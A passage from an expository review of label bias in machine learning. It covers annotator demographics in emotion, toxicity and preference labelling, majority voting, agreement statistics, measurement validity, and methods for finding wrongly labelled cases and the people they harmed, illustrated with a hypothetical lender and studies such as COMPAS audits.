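| Voted label matches the women | 59.9% | 70.0% |
| Matches the men, where the sexes disagreed | 67.7% | 56.2% |
| Matches the women, where the sexes disagreed | 32.3% | 43.8% |
| Kappa, all raters | 0.446 | 0.421 |
| Kappa, men only | 0.467 | 0.372 |
| Kappa, women only | 0.434 | 0.413 |

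In IEMOCAP the voted label was much closer to the men's ratings, although the women outnumbered them. The difference was largest for neutral speech, where the label matched the men 90% of the time and the women 35%. In the podcast data, the label was closer to the women's ratings over all recordings but closer to the men's where the sexes disagreed. These two results contradict each other, because by Chien and Lee's definition the label matches both sexes on all the other recordings.

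The kappa figures test whether the sex of the raters explains their disagreements. If it did, men would agree with each other more than raters do overall, and so would women. In the podcasts, neither group did. In IEMOCAP, only the men did, and by just 0.02. Chien and Lee conclude that sex was the main source of bias in IEMOCAP and that individual differences mattered more in the podcasts. The podcast result supports them, but the IEMOCAP kappas are weak evidence because only two of the raters were men.

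Chien and Lee then trained models to recognise each emotion while removing information about the raters' sex. One part of the program predicted the raters' sex from the model's internal description of a recording, and the training favoured descriptions that made this difficult. As they applied the method to a larger share of the recordings on which men and women had disagreed, the models came closer to demographic parity but their consistency scores fell, especially once the share passed 70%. The fall was generally under 4% in IEMOCAP and reached around 20% in the podcasts.

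They attribute the larger fall to the podcasts' larger and more varied pool of raters. That is plausible, but the collections also differ in language, size and whether the speakers were acting, and two collections are too few to separate these causes.

In another experiment, they sorted the disputed recordings into quarters by Wasserstein (or Earthmover) distance and pulled the descriptions in each quarter closer together. For neutral speech in the podcasts, consistency was 0.675 using the quarter with the smallest distances and 0.508 using the quarter with the largest. The parity score, for which 0 is ideal, improved only from 0.426 to 0.402. This fits Dwork and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that similar treatment brings nearly equal rates only when the groups are close together.

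These figures don't show who was right. Chien and Lee had no true labels and tested their models against the voted ones, so they measured disagreement rather than error. The vote in IEMOCAP mostly kept any mistakes the men made in hearing neutral speech and mostly corrected any the women made.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

Social media companies find abusive posts with software trained on posts that paid workers have labelled. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that these workers tended to mark tweets in African American English, a dialect common among black Americans, as offensive. They studied two widely used datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, and used a program to estimate the probability that each tweet was in the dialect. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset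 and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

Models trained on the labels repeated the pattern. Among tweets that the workers had not marked as offensive, a model trained on the smaller dataset classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, but only 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. These rates exclude harmless tweets that the workers had marked as offensive, so they may understate the problem. In a separate collection of tweets by users who had stated their race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely as others to be classified as offensive.

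A correlation alone could mean that the tweets really were more offensive. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet in one dialect is no more toxic than in another, and acknowledge that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms. They also had three separate sets of workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each set. One set saw only the text, one also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and one had instructions to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

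| What the workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row were statistically significant except the dialect difference in the last column. Part of the original pattern therefore came from workers who did not recognise the dialect or did not take it into account. Sap and colleagues note that some workers may also have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

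Many annotators make this error about one group of writers, as in case 1. Although 75% of the workers in the experiment were white, it did not test whether the error was confined to white annotators. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study with the same lead researcher, did test this, and reports that the annotators' beliefs affected their ratings of posts in African American English but their own race did not. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the results, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate such posts as toxic and less likely to rate anti-black language as toxic, so an auditor who sorted these annotators by race would have missed the pattern.

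### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is inferring how a person behaves from the average behaviour of that person's group. Suppose women mark 60% of a set of disputed comments as toxic and men mark 50%. Half of the women mark 80% and the other half 40%, while half of the men mark 70% and the other half 30%. The difference between the averages is real, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variance between annotators. A randomly chosen man will be stricter than a randomly chosen woman a quarter of the time.

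In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing annotators' groups helps to predict their labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 Americans had given to 22,360 comments. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate part for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. In a second version, they added a part for each demographic group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. In a third, they kept the group parts but assigned annotators to groups at random, to check whether any improvement came merely from making the model larger.

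The demographic model did not predict any group's labels significantly better than the basic model or the one with random groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average score for women's labels was 62.3, compared with 62.2 for the basic model and 62.4 for the one with random groups. For men's labels, the scores were 67.7, 68.0 and 67.6, in the same order.

Sap and colleagues found a pattern in the average of many annotators' labels, while Orlikowski and colleagues tried to predict each annotator's labels, so their results do not conflict. The basic model in the Orlikowski experiment had already learned from about 20 labels by each person. A lender that has read 20 of a reviewer's decisions may likewise learn little more from the reviewer's age. Demographics might still help predict the labels of annotators whose past labels are unknown.

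In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about annotators helps a language model predict their individual ratings. They trained the model on five combined datasets, in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but using an identification number for each annotator instead improved predictions much more. Neither helped noticeably for new annotators.

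The improvement from demographics came mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her. For annotators with common profiles, demographics gave no consistent benefit.

Earlier studies may have found demographic differences partly because they treated ratings by the same person as independent. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed datasets of harmful language with a statistical model that gives each annotator a personal tendency to rate high or low. One dataset has 13,036 ratings of offensiveness by 262 people, about 50 each. If an analysis ignores who gave each rating, one unusually strict woman counts as about 50 independent pieces of evidence about women. The original study of this dataset reported demographic differences, but when the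 model included personal tendencies, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, either in this dataset or in a second one on hate speech.

Some effects remained for particular kinds of text. Whether a comment contained hateful words affected older annotators' ratings of offensiveness more than younger annotators' ratings. The patterns varied between datasets, and annotators' attitudes, such as whether they considered hate speech a problem, also mattered. Other work finds large demographic effects. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), gender and age made no significant difference to whether annotators called a tweet sexist, but black annotators' odds of doing so were 5.5 times white annotators' odds. Even in that study, the content of the tweet mattered more than who was reading it.

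Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They divide a person's judgement into the general view of a text, a shift typical of people with that person's demographic profile, and a personal remainder. In three datasets, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and the rates for pairs of annotators from the same group and pairs from different groups differed by at most about 3 percentage points.

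Averaging makes small shifts easier to see. If the personal remainders are independent and each has variance σ², the average over n annotators has a remainder with variance

σ² / n

In a single annotator's labels, individual variation hides a shift shared by the whole group. Averaging over 25 annotators reduces the variance to a 25th but leaves the shift the same size. Giving language models the annotators' profiles and asking them to reason from these made almost no difference to predictions for individuals. Accuracy, averaged over the two labels, went from 58.7% to 58.8%. But the mean squared error in predicting the share of all annotators who would find a text offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of this gain may come simply from more varied answers. Without information about the annotators, a model will tend to repeat the same yes-or-no answer to a text, so the average of its answers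 will often be close to 0 or 1, even when people are divided.

An auditor can therefore detect a shared bias from a group's average without learning which annotators are responsible. If a lender found that its older reviewers were stricter towards Q on average, it could not conclude that any particular older reviewer was stricter. It would have to look at that reviewer's decisions or test the reviewer on files with verified answers.

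### What a majority vote removes

Many datasets keep only one label per item, chosen by majority vote. Suppose three reviewers read every loan file. In case 2, the two careful reviewers outvote the careless one. In case 3, the vote would be right even if both prejudiced reviewers served with a careful one, because the two never wrong the same person. In case 1, all three reviewers make the same errors, so voting corrects none of them.

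Voting thus corrects errors that annotators make separately but keeps those that most of them share. It also removes the dissenting labels that might have revealed a shared error. Suppose 20% of annotators would label an item correctly, the other 80% share a mistake, and five annotators chosen at random judge each such item. The correct answer then makes up 20% of the individual labels but wins the majority vote on only about 6% of the items. If the dataset records only the winning label, no one can build the reviewer-by-group table that exposed case 3.

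Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, give an example in which a minority of annotators was right. They asked doctors, health equity experts and members of the public to look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. One answer repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between black and white patients. Only one of five doctors and one of five equity experts marked it as biased, so a majority vote in either panel would have labeled it unbiased.

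The voting rule also affected how much the rater groups seemed to differ. On one set of questions, doctors reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. Such differences shrank when Pfohl and colleagues counted an answer as biased only if most raters in a group thought so, and grew when one rater was enough. The one-rater rule would have flagged the skin thickness answer, but it also counts every false alarm.

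Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured small differences between demographic groups, which suggests that outvoted annotators often have no single demographic trait in common. By contrast, *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes majority voting as a main way discrimination enters a dataset and holds that the result typically reflects a Western, white and male perspective, which may be true of some datasets.

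Keeping every label has a drawback too, because some dissent is just error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear instructions, from signal, meaning disagreement that arises because the task draws on people's beliefs and experiences. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built a statistical model to tell the two apart. It assumes that each group of annotators has its own correct label for every item, and that each annotator gives the group's label with probability θ, which differs between annotators, and otherwise answers by personal habit, regardless of the item. The model estimates the groups' labels and each annotator's θ together.

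The test of NUTMEG used artificial data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority, and five labels per item. As the two groups disagreed about more items, majority voting and older statistical methods got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of annotators' reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one correct label for everyone. That assumption can make careful members of a minority look careless.

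Capturing a small group's views takes many more labels per item. When 30% of annotators belonged to the minority, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on its views, but at 10% even 15 labels would not have been enough. On real data, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions of how groups rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suspect that opinions on offensiveness did not divide along demographic lines.

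*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how they label, not by who they are. This could group annotators who share a prejudice but no demographic trait. It only works if the annotators have labelled some of the same items, and the two reviewers in case 3 had not.

A lender should be careful with any method that gives each group of reviewers its own correct label, because creditworthiness, unlike offensiveness, has a single true answer. If one group rejected everyone from the district, the method would treat those rejections as correct for that group.

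### Preferences between chatbot answers

Companies that build language models face the same choice when they collect preference data. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the company trains its model to produce answers that people prefer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging these preferences suppresses minority views. Someone who differs from the majority about formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them badly in all three.

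An average also hides how much people disagreed. A mean score of 3 out of 5 can come from five annotators who all chose 3, or from two who chose 1, one who chose 3 and two who chose 5. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, first appeared with only its annotators' mean scores, and its makers later released the individual ones. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing individual scores and compares this to courts, which decide by majority but publish dissenting opinions. It also cites an analysis showing that developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were after 2022. Without that information, outsiders cannot check for differences between groups.

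Comparing groups of annotators takes a lot of data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports substantial differences between groups in which language model they prefer. One of its datasets records voters' ethnic group, and the smallest group listed cast 1,392 votes on 15 models. That is about 13 votes for each possible pair of models, so chance could reverse many of the preferences.

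People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. If one person's preferences are that unstable, a disagreement between two people about one pair of answers is weak evidence of a lasting difference between them, let alone between their groups.

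### The choice of agreement statistic

In Sap and colleagues' experiment on tweets, two workers agreed 76% of the time about whether a tweet could offend someone and 74% of the time about whether it offended them personally, but kappa was 0.48 for the first question and 0.30 for the second. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which is more likely when one answer is much more common, so similar rates of agreement can produce different kappas.

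This can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose two raters assess 100 people from each of two groups as high or low risk.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Both say high risk | 42 | 6 |
| Only the first rater says high risk | 8 | 6 |
| Only the second rater says high risk | 8 | 6 |
| Both say low risk | 42 | 82 |
| Agreement | 84% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.68 | 0.76 |

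The adjusted version, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is 2p_o − 1. It sets chance agreement at one half, regardless of how common each answer is. The raters are less reliable about the second group when measured by kappa, but about the first when measured by adjusted kappa.

Each result supports a different complaint. The two raters disagree on 16% of the first group and 12% of the second, so the first group has more people whose treatment depends on who assessed them. But among people the first rater calls high risk, the second rater agrees on 42 of 50 in the first group (84%) and only 6 of 12 in the second (50%). If a high-risk rating can keep someone in prison, members of the second group who receive one have more reason to ask for another opinion.

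Räz found the same reversal in a simulation based on COMPAS data, which covers 6,167 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2,100 of them white. Räz trained a simple model to predict rearrest and created an artificial second rater by adding errors to a copy of the defendants' records. The errors changed up to 30% of the entries for features such as charge type and number of earlier offences, but not race. They were equally common for white and non-white defendants, so the second rater had no built-in prejudice. Räz then compared the predictions from the original and altered records.

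Adjusted kappa showed that the predictions were less reliable for non-white defendants. Ordinary kappa showed no clear difference when the errors were small, but as the errors grew it showed lower reliability for white defendants. This happened because the model rated fewer white defendants as high risk, which lowers ordinary kappa. A third statistic, which compares risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, also showed lower reliability for white defendants.

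Räz presents the simulation as a proof of concept. The errors were artificial, and the dataset lacks answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, which has more than 130 items. But the result shows that equally careless treatment of two groups can produce a reliability gap in either direction, depending on the statistic. With real raters, Pfohl and colleagues similarly found that doctors generally did at least as well as the other groups by one measure of agreement, and equity experts did by another.

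Räz recommends reporting both versions of kappa, along with how common each rating is and how much the raters differ in their use of it. However, Räz cites a review of 53 studies of American risk assessment tools in which only two studies gave any figure for inter-rater reliability. Räz knew of no published study of inter-rater reliability for COMPAS, where measuring it would require a second rater to repeat assessments that can take up to an hour each.

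## What it takes to find the wrong labels and the people they harmed

In case 1, two readings of the files agree perfectly, yet both get the same 20 labels wrong. Social scientists would call these labels reliable, because repeating the measurement gives the same result, but not valid, because they don't measure what they are meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) argues that labels and similarity scores are measurements too, so someone has to show that they are valid before anyone relies on them.

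### Labels and distances as measurements

Nobody can directly observe creditworthiness, need for care or the risk that someone will reoffend. Jacobs and Wallach call such qualities constructs. An institution infers them from something observable, such as a reviewer's verdict, a medical bill or an arrest, and the inference always rests on assumptions. Even inferring someone's height rests on assumptions. The heights people give on dating websites are misleading, because men exaggerate more often than women, and by more.

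Poor reliability is fairly easy to notice. One respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a system that rates teachers by their students' test results, and 96 the following year. Validity takes more work to establish. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for it, of which these four matter most for labels:

| Kind of validity | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover what is relevant and nothing else? | COMPAS treats a new arrest as reoffending, which misses crimes without an arrest and includes false arrests |
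| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measurements of the same thing? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to construct it? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally ill |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Teachers lost their jobs over scores that may have been inaccurate |

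Agreement between two measurements is good evidence only if one of them is already known to be sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably match those of other tools that use arrests in the same way, which would give a false sense of security.

On this view, neither family of fairness definitions tests the labels. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration assume that the label is correct. Individual fairness assumes that the similarity measure is correct, but Jacobs and Wallach regard similarity as a contested construct, so people disagree about what it is even before the question of how to measure it. Demographic parity uses neither, but treating a gap as proof of wrong labels requires assuming that the groups are alike. Jacobs and Wallach quote a description of this problem as "layers of bias", in which each layer depends on the ones below it and "the fairness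 of the top layers is irrelevant" if the foundations are unsound.

That last conclusion is too strong for a lender looking for errors, because the gap between P and Q in case 1 was useful even though the labels were unsound.

### How likely each label is to be wrong

Once a lender accepts that some labels are wrong, it needs to know whose. Nagaraj and colleagues study this using a quantity they call regret, which compares two kinds of mistake. A model makes an anticipated mistake when its prediction differs from the observed label, which an analyst can see, and an actual mistake when its prediction differs from the true label. A person's regret is 1 if the model makes exactly one of these mistakes about them, and 0 if it makes both or neither.

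When there are only two possible labels, exactly one of them happens whenever the observed label is wrong, whatever the model predicts. So

expected regret = Pr(Ỹ ≠ Y | Ỹ, X)

where X stands for the person's features. Expected regret is therefore the chance that a label is wrong, given everything the analyst can observe. Training a better model cannot reduce it. The only remedies are to correct labels or to make fewer predictions.

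Even rare errors can put many labels in doubt. Nagaraj and colleagues imagine a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses 10% of those who have it. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease and the test misses 10, so only 1% of the labels are wrong. But the 10 missed patients and the 900 healthy ones all have a negative label. Any of these 910 patients could be one of the 10, so 91% of the labels are in doubt. Nagaraj and colleagues call this a "lottery of mistakes".

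For errors by group, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a negative label is wrong:

Pr(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 0) = bε⁺ / [ bε⁺ + (1 − b)(1 − ε⁻) ]

As before, b is the true base rate, ε⁺ is the share of positives with a negative label, and ε⁻ is the share of negatives with a positive label. In the screening example, the answer is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%.

Suppose the lender in case 1 somehow learns that reviewers missed 40% of Q's good risks and approved no bad ones. Since 30% of Q have positive labels, the true base rate must be 50%. The formula then gives 0.2/0.7, so the lender estimates a 2 in 7 chance that each of the 70 people in Q with a negative label was wronged. It knows that there are 20 victims but cannot identify any of them. Its estimate is also wrong for all 70 people, because the real chance is 1 in 2 for the 40 people in the district and zero for the 30 rejected people outside it.

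### The clinical experiments

To see how this works with real data, Nagaraj and colleagues used five medical datasets with between 3,456 and 62,916 patients. They treated the existing labels as true and flipped 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive ones. They then trained models in two ways. One ignored the flips, and the other used a corrected penalty of the kind described earlier for known error rates. These are the results of the simpler type of model on the lung cancer data:

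| Positive labels flipped | Error rate, flips ignored | Error rate, corrected penalty | Regret, either way | Patients in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.7% | 30.8% | 2.5% | 52.7% |
| 20% | 33.7% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 60.2% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 31.1% | 19.7% | 69.9% |

The error rates here compare predictions with the true labels. The correction worked well on average, keeping the error rate near 31% however many labels were flipped, but it left regret unchanged. A hospital using the corrected model would make fewer mistakes overall but would be no better at telling which of its records were wrong.

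Nagaraj and colleagues combine the error rates with the features to learn more about individuals. In each of many rounds, their program draws a plausible set of errors at random, reverses those labels and trains a model on the result. A person's ambiguity score is the share of rounds in which the model's prediction differs from that round's version of the label. On data about patients in shock, with 40% of positives flipped, they dropped the most ambiguous fifth of the training cases. This cut the error on true labels by 14.9% compared with a baseline method.

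They acknowledge that the program needs the right model of how errors arise. In case 1, suppose the lender tells the program that each of the 70 rejected members of Q has a 2 in 7 chance of being wrongly labeled, and that the files otherwise separate good risks from bad ones. If the files include addresses, most people in the district still have a negative label in every round, so the models learn to refuse them. The prediction then differs from the redrawn label only when the program has reversed that label, and all 70 people have an ambiguity score of about 0.29. If the lender removes the addresses, the models accept anyone whose file looks creditworthy. The 20 wronged applicants then score about 0.71, and the other 50 still score 0.29. The program can therefore identify the wronged applicants only after the lender has decided that the district should not count.

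### What a pair of files proves

Ben-David and colleagues argue that individual unfairness always leaves a finite amount of evidence. They say a fairness definition has the k-finite evidence property if every violation involves a set of at most k people whose treatment proves it. Any other model that treats those people as the first model did must also count as unfair, in any population that includes them. For the Lipschitz condition, k is 2.

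Group definitions lack this property. In case 1, positive labels go to 50% of P and 30% of Q. If the lender adds the files of 40 more members of Q, all with positive labels, the share in Q becomes 70 out of 140, or 50%. The labels now satisfy demographic parity, although those of the original 200 people have not changed. Two applicants with the same file and different labels still violate individual fairness, no matter how many other files the lender adds.

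The Lipschitz condition does not specify which of the two people the model mistreated. Ben-David and colleagues want a definition of fairness to count some outcomes as better than others, and would identify the person with the worse outcome as the one mistreated.

When used to check labels, this rule can flag the wrong person as mislabeled. Perhaps both applicants are bad risks, and a reviewer approved one of them by mistake. The rejected applicant was treated worse than someone just like them, but was labeled correctly.

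Ben-David and colleagues draw a similar distinction between unfair and mistaken treatment. They imagine a student whom one university rejects and who later graduates with distinction from another. The degree suggests that the first university misjudged the student. Better evidence of unfairness would be a friend from the same school whom the first university admitted with lower grades. A search for wrong labels needs evidence like the degree, which bears on whether the judgement was true.

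An institution could also respond to such evidence without helping anyone, as iFlipper did with the three applicants. If a lender accepts only one of m similar applicants, the m − 1 rejected applicants could each sue, and the lender can prevent all of these lawsuits by rejecting the accepted applicant too.

Ben-David and colleagues suggest also using the evidence to compare groups, by calculating the share of each group that can show mistreatment. If the similarity measure in case 1 ignores the district, each of the 20 wronged applicants can point to four approved people with nearly identical files. The share is then 20% in Q and zero in P, and the lender has the names of the wronged applicants as well as the gap between the groups. If the measure includes the district, the share is zero in both groups. Ben-David and colleagues concede that observed labels may be biased in ways their framework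 cannot address.

### The standard that reviewers apply

Better evidence has to come from outside the labels, such as from cases for which someone has verified the right answer. Bakalar and colleagues describe how Facebook could use such cases to test the reviewers who decide whether posts break its bullying rules. Experts would judge a sample of the posts, and the company would compare the reviewers' labels with the experts'.

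Comparing error rates would be simplest, but they depend heavily on how many easy cases each group has. Nobody mistakes "Happy birthday!" for bullying, so a group whose members post many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate even if reviewers judge its doubtful posts harshly. Bakalar and colleagues therefore try to estimate how sure reviewers need to be before giving a positive label.

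They use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s and have applied to radar operators and medical diagnosis. In this theory, a reviewer forms an impression of a case's strength, called the signal, and gives a positive label if the signal exceeds a threshold t. Signals for truly negative cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those for truly positive cases follow a bell curve of the same width centred on d′. The larger d′ is, the easier it is to tell the two kinds of case apart.

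The error rates determine both numbers. If F is the false positive rate, M is the share of positives that reviewers miss and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − F)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(M)

With a base rate of b, a case exactly at the threshold has this probability of being truly positive:

implied threshold = 1 / [ 1 + ((1 − b)/b) × exp(d′²/2 − td′) ]

Consider three groups of loan applicants for whom a lender has verified answers:

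| Group | True base rate | False positive rate | Good risks missed | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 7% | 31% | 73% |
| C | 30% | 8% | 28% | 50% |

The error rates for B and C are almost the same, and both look harsh next to A's. But reviewers hold only B to a stricter standard. They approve members of A and C who are more likely than not to repay, but require a 73% chance of repayment for members of B. C's error rates differ from A's because C contains fewer good risks.

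This lets an auditor who compares groups distinguish strict reviewers from a difference in base rates, which error rates alone cannot do. It can also identify individual reviewers if the lender has enough verified cases to fit the model to each one, but it does not identify the applicants they wronged. In case 3, the lender would have to fit the model to each reviewer, because the two prejudices cancel out when the labels are pooled. Bakalar and colleagues suggest encouraging reviewers who are too strict or too lenient to change their thresholds. If the problem is general, they suggest rewriting the guidelines or changing how the company selects reviewers.

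Bakalar and colleagues present the method without results for real reviewers and discuss several of its weaknesses. Two bell curves cannot describe cases that fall into three types, such as clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous. A low d′ may mean that the task is hard or that the reviewers are careless about one group. The formulas also give no finite threshold when reviewers never approve a bad risk, as in case 1. Finally, the experts have to be right, because if they shared the reviewers' view of the district, the verified answers would confirm the error.

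### How many errors would overturn a finding

Auditors often have no verified labels, but they can still calculate how many wrong labels it would take to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict reoffending. The observed label is a new arrest, and the true label is a new offence. People who reoffend without being arrested are hidden recidivists, and α is their share of the group.

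For simplicity, Fogliato and colleagues assume that there are no false arrests and that only the white group has hidden recidivists. One can also read α as the extra share of hidden recidivists among white defendants compared with black defendants. The researchers work out the best and worst cases without assuming anything about who the hidden recidivists are.

The lender's earlier example with random errors shows how this works. Of 100 members of Q, the model accepted 24 of the 30 with positive labels and 26 of the 70 with negative ones. Suppose 20 of the negative labels are wrong. The group then has 50 good risks. If the model refused all 20 wronged people, its real true positive rate is 24/50, or 48%. If it accepted all of them, the rate is 44/50, or 88%. In general,

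p₁₁ / (p₁ + α) ≤ real true positive rate ≤ (p₁₁ + α) / (p₁ + α)

where p₁ is the share of the group with a positive label and p₁₁ is the share with a positive label whom the model accepts. (The upper limit requires at least α of the group to be accepted despite a negative label.) The real false positive rate lies between 12% and 52% by the same reasoning. The actual rates were 80% and 20%, so the limits are correct but very wide.

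The limits are more informative when a small amount of error matters. Supporters of COMPAS defended it as calibrated by race, since black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested about equally often. Fogliato and colleagues found that 20 hidden recidivists among the white defendants could make COMPAS fail a standard test of calibration if all 20 had a score of 8 out of 10. If no more than 10% of the true recidivists at any score could be hidden, 30 would be enough. By another test, calibration would fail once hidden recidivists made up about 7% of white defendants, wherever they were in the data.

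They also examined the suggestion that COMPAS's error rates are unequal only because black and white defendants reoffend at different rates. For the two groups to reoffend equally often, another 12% of white defendants would have to be hidden recidivists. The gaps in error rates would then be larger than the measured gaps under most ways of distributing those hidden recidivists.

In data from Pennsylvania, a tool that Fogliato and colleagues built seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That result would disappear if 1,001 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested, which is 6.9% of all the white offenders who would then count as recidivists. An official who lowered white offenders' scores to correct the tool might therefore add a bias instead of removing one.

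Whether such numbers are realistic depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing has little effect on arrests for violent crimes, and stronger evidence that it affects drug arrests. An auditor can use the calculation to see how sensitive a comparison between groups is to label errors, but not to measure how many labels are wrong or identify whose they are. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues add that the approach still relies on a small set of benchmark datasets, and prefer to vary the amount of error themselves.

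### Tracing mistakes back to labels

A different approach starts with a model's mistakes and searches for the training labels that caused them. In principle, one could remove each training example in turn, retrain the model and see what changed, but this would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. The influence of training example j on test example k is

influence = −∇Lₖ · H⁻¹ · ∇Lⱼ

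L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about an example. ∇L is how much that loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total training loss curves around the finished model. A positive result means that giving example j more weight would make the model worse on example k, so j's label is worth checking.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested a way to find wrong labels on pictures of handwritten digits. They took 5,842 fours and 5,949 nines and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. After training a small neural network, they calculated each training image's average influence on the test images that the network got wrong. With a suitable cut-off, they caught almost 90% of the false fours (roughly 1,070 images) and flagged 0.40% of the correctly labelled images (roughly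 42).

Jørgensen and colleagues then tested a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, changing 20% of the positive labels to negative. The wrong labels again tended to have higher scores, but this time their scores overlapped much more with those of the correct labels. For one X-ray that the model had misclassified, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels, and some of the others had odd patterns or artefacts. The researchers suggest that the model may not have learned the images well enough, and that calculating H for only its last layer made the scores less accurate. In both experiments they flipped labels at random within one class, which is easier to detect than the pattern in case 1.

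Influence functions can also link the two families of fairness definition. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) replace the loss on one test example with a measure of the model's performance on a whole group, such as its calibration error. They then use the formula to rank individual training labels by how much each affects that group. On datasets with flipped labels, this ranking was 10% to 40% better than methods based on loss alone at finding the examples whose correction would improve the group's results. An auditor who has found a gap between groups can use the ranking to decide which files to check first.

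Finding the wrong labels and the people they harmed depends on the test labels. The copying model in case 1 makes no mistakes on the reviewers' labels, so there are no errors to trace. If the lender had true labels for a few people in the district, tracing the model's errors on them would probably lead to the other creditworthy residents with negative labels. Test labels for small groups need the most care. When Adebayo and colleagues kept a model fixed and flipped 10% of the test labels at random, the model's measured calibration error on an income task changed by at least 20%. Across all their datasets, the effect was larger for the smallest group than for the largest. Some audits don't need true labels. Parikh and colleagues used one on image outlines, but they treat its results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of error. They also found that it fails when the bias is total,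 as it is in the district.

### Checking a sample

The most direct method is to have someone establish the right answer for some of the cases. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) did this in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* after finding that models which decide whether an X-ray is normal worked much worse for older patients. The labels came from a program that searches radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease. A radiologist on the team reread 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "No Finding".

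The program's labels were poor for every age group, but worst for patients over 80 and best for those aged 18 to 40. The models' performance followed the same order. So part of what looked like a fault in the models may have been a fault in the labels used to train and test them. The check covered only reports that the program had labelled normal, so it could not show how many healthy patients the program had labelled ill. And because the radiologist read the reports, the check could not find any disease that the original doctor had missed.

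*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), another study of chest X-rays, came to a different conclusion. It reports that a model's performance varied by race, age and, to a lesser degree, sex, but that radiologists were not more uncertain about any one group. The paper infers that label errors were probably not a major cause of the variation. This is weaker evidence than a reread sample, because doctors who all make the same mistake about a group of patients may be quite certain of it, as the reviewers in case 1 were.

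Asking several people to relabel each case may not help either. In *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023) found that combining crowd workers' answers, by majority vote or other methods, can still produce biased labels. Standard methods for correcting label bias were ineffective in their tests.

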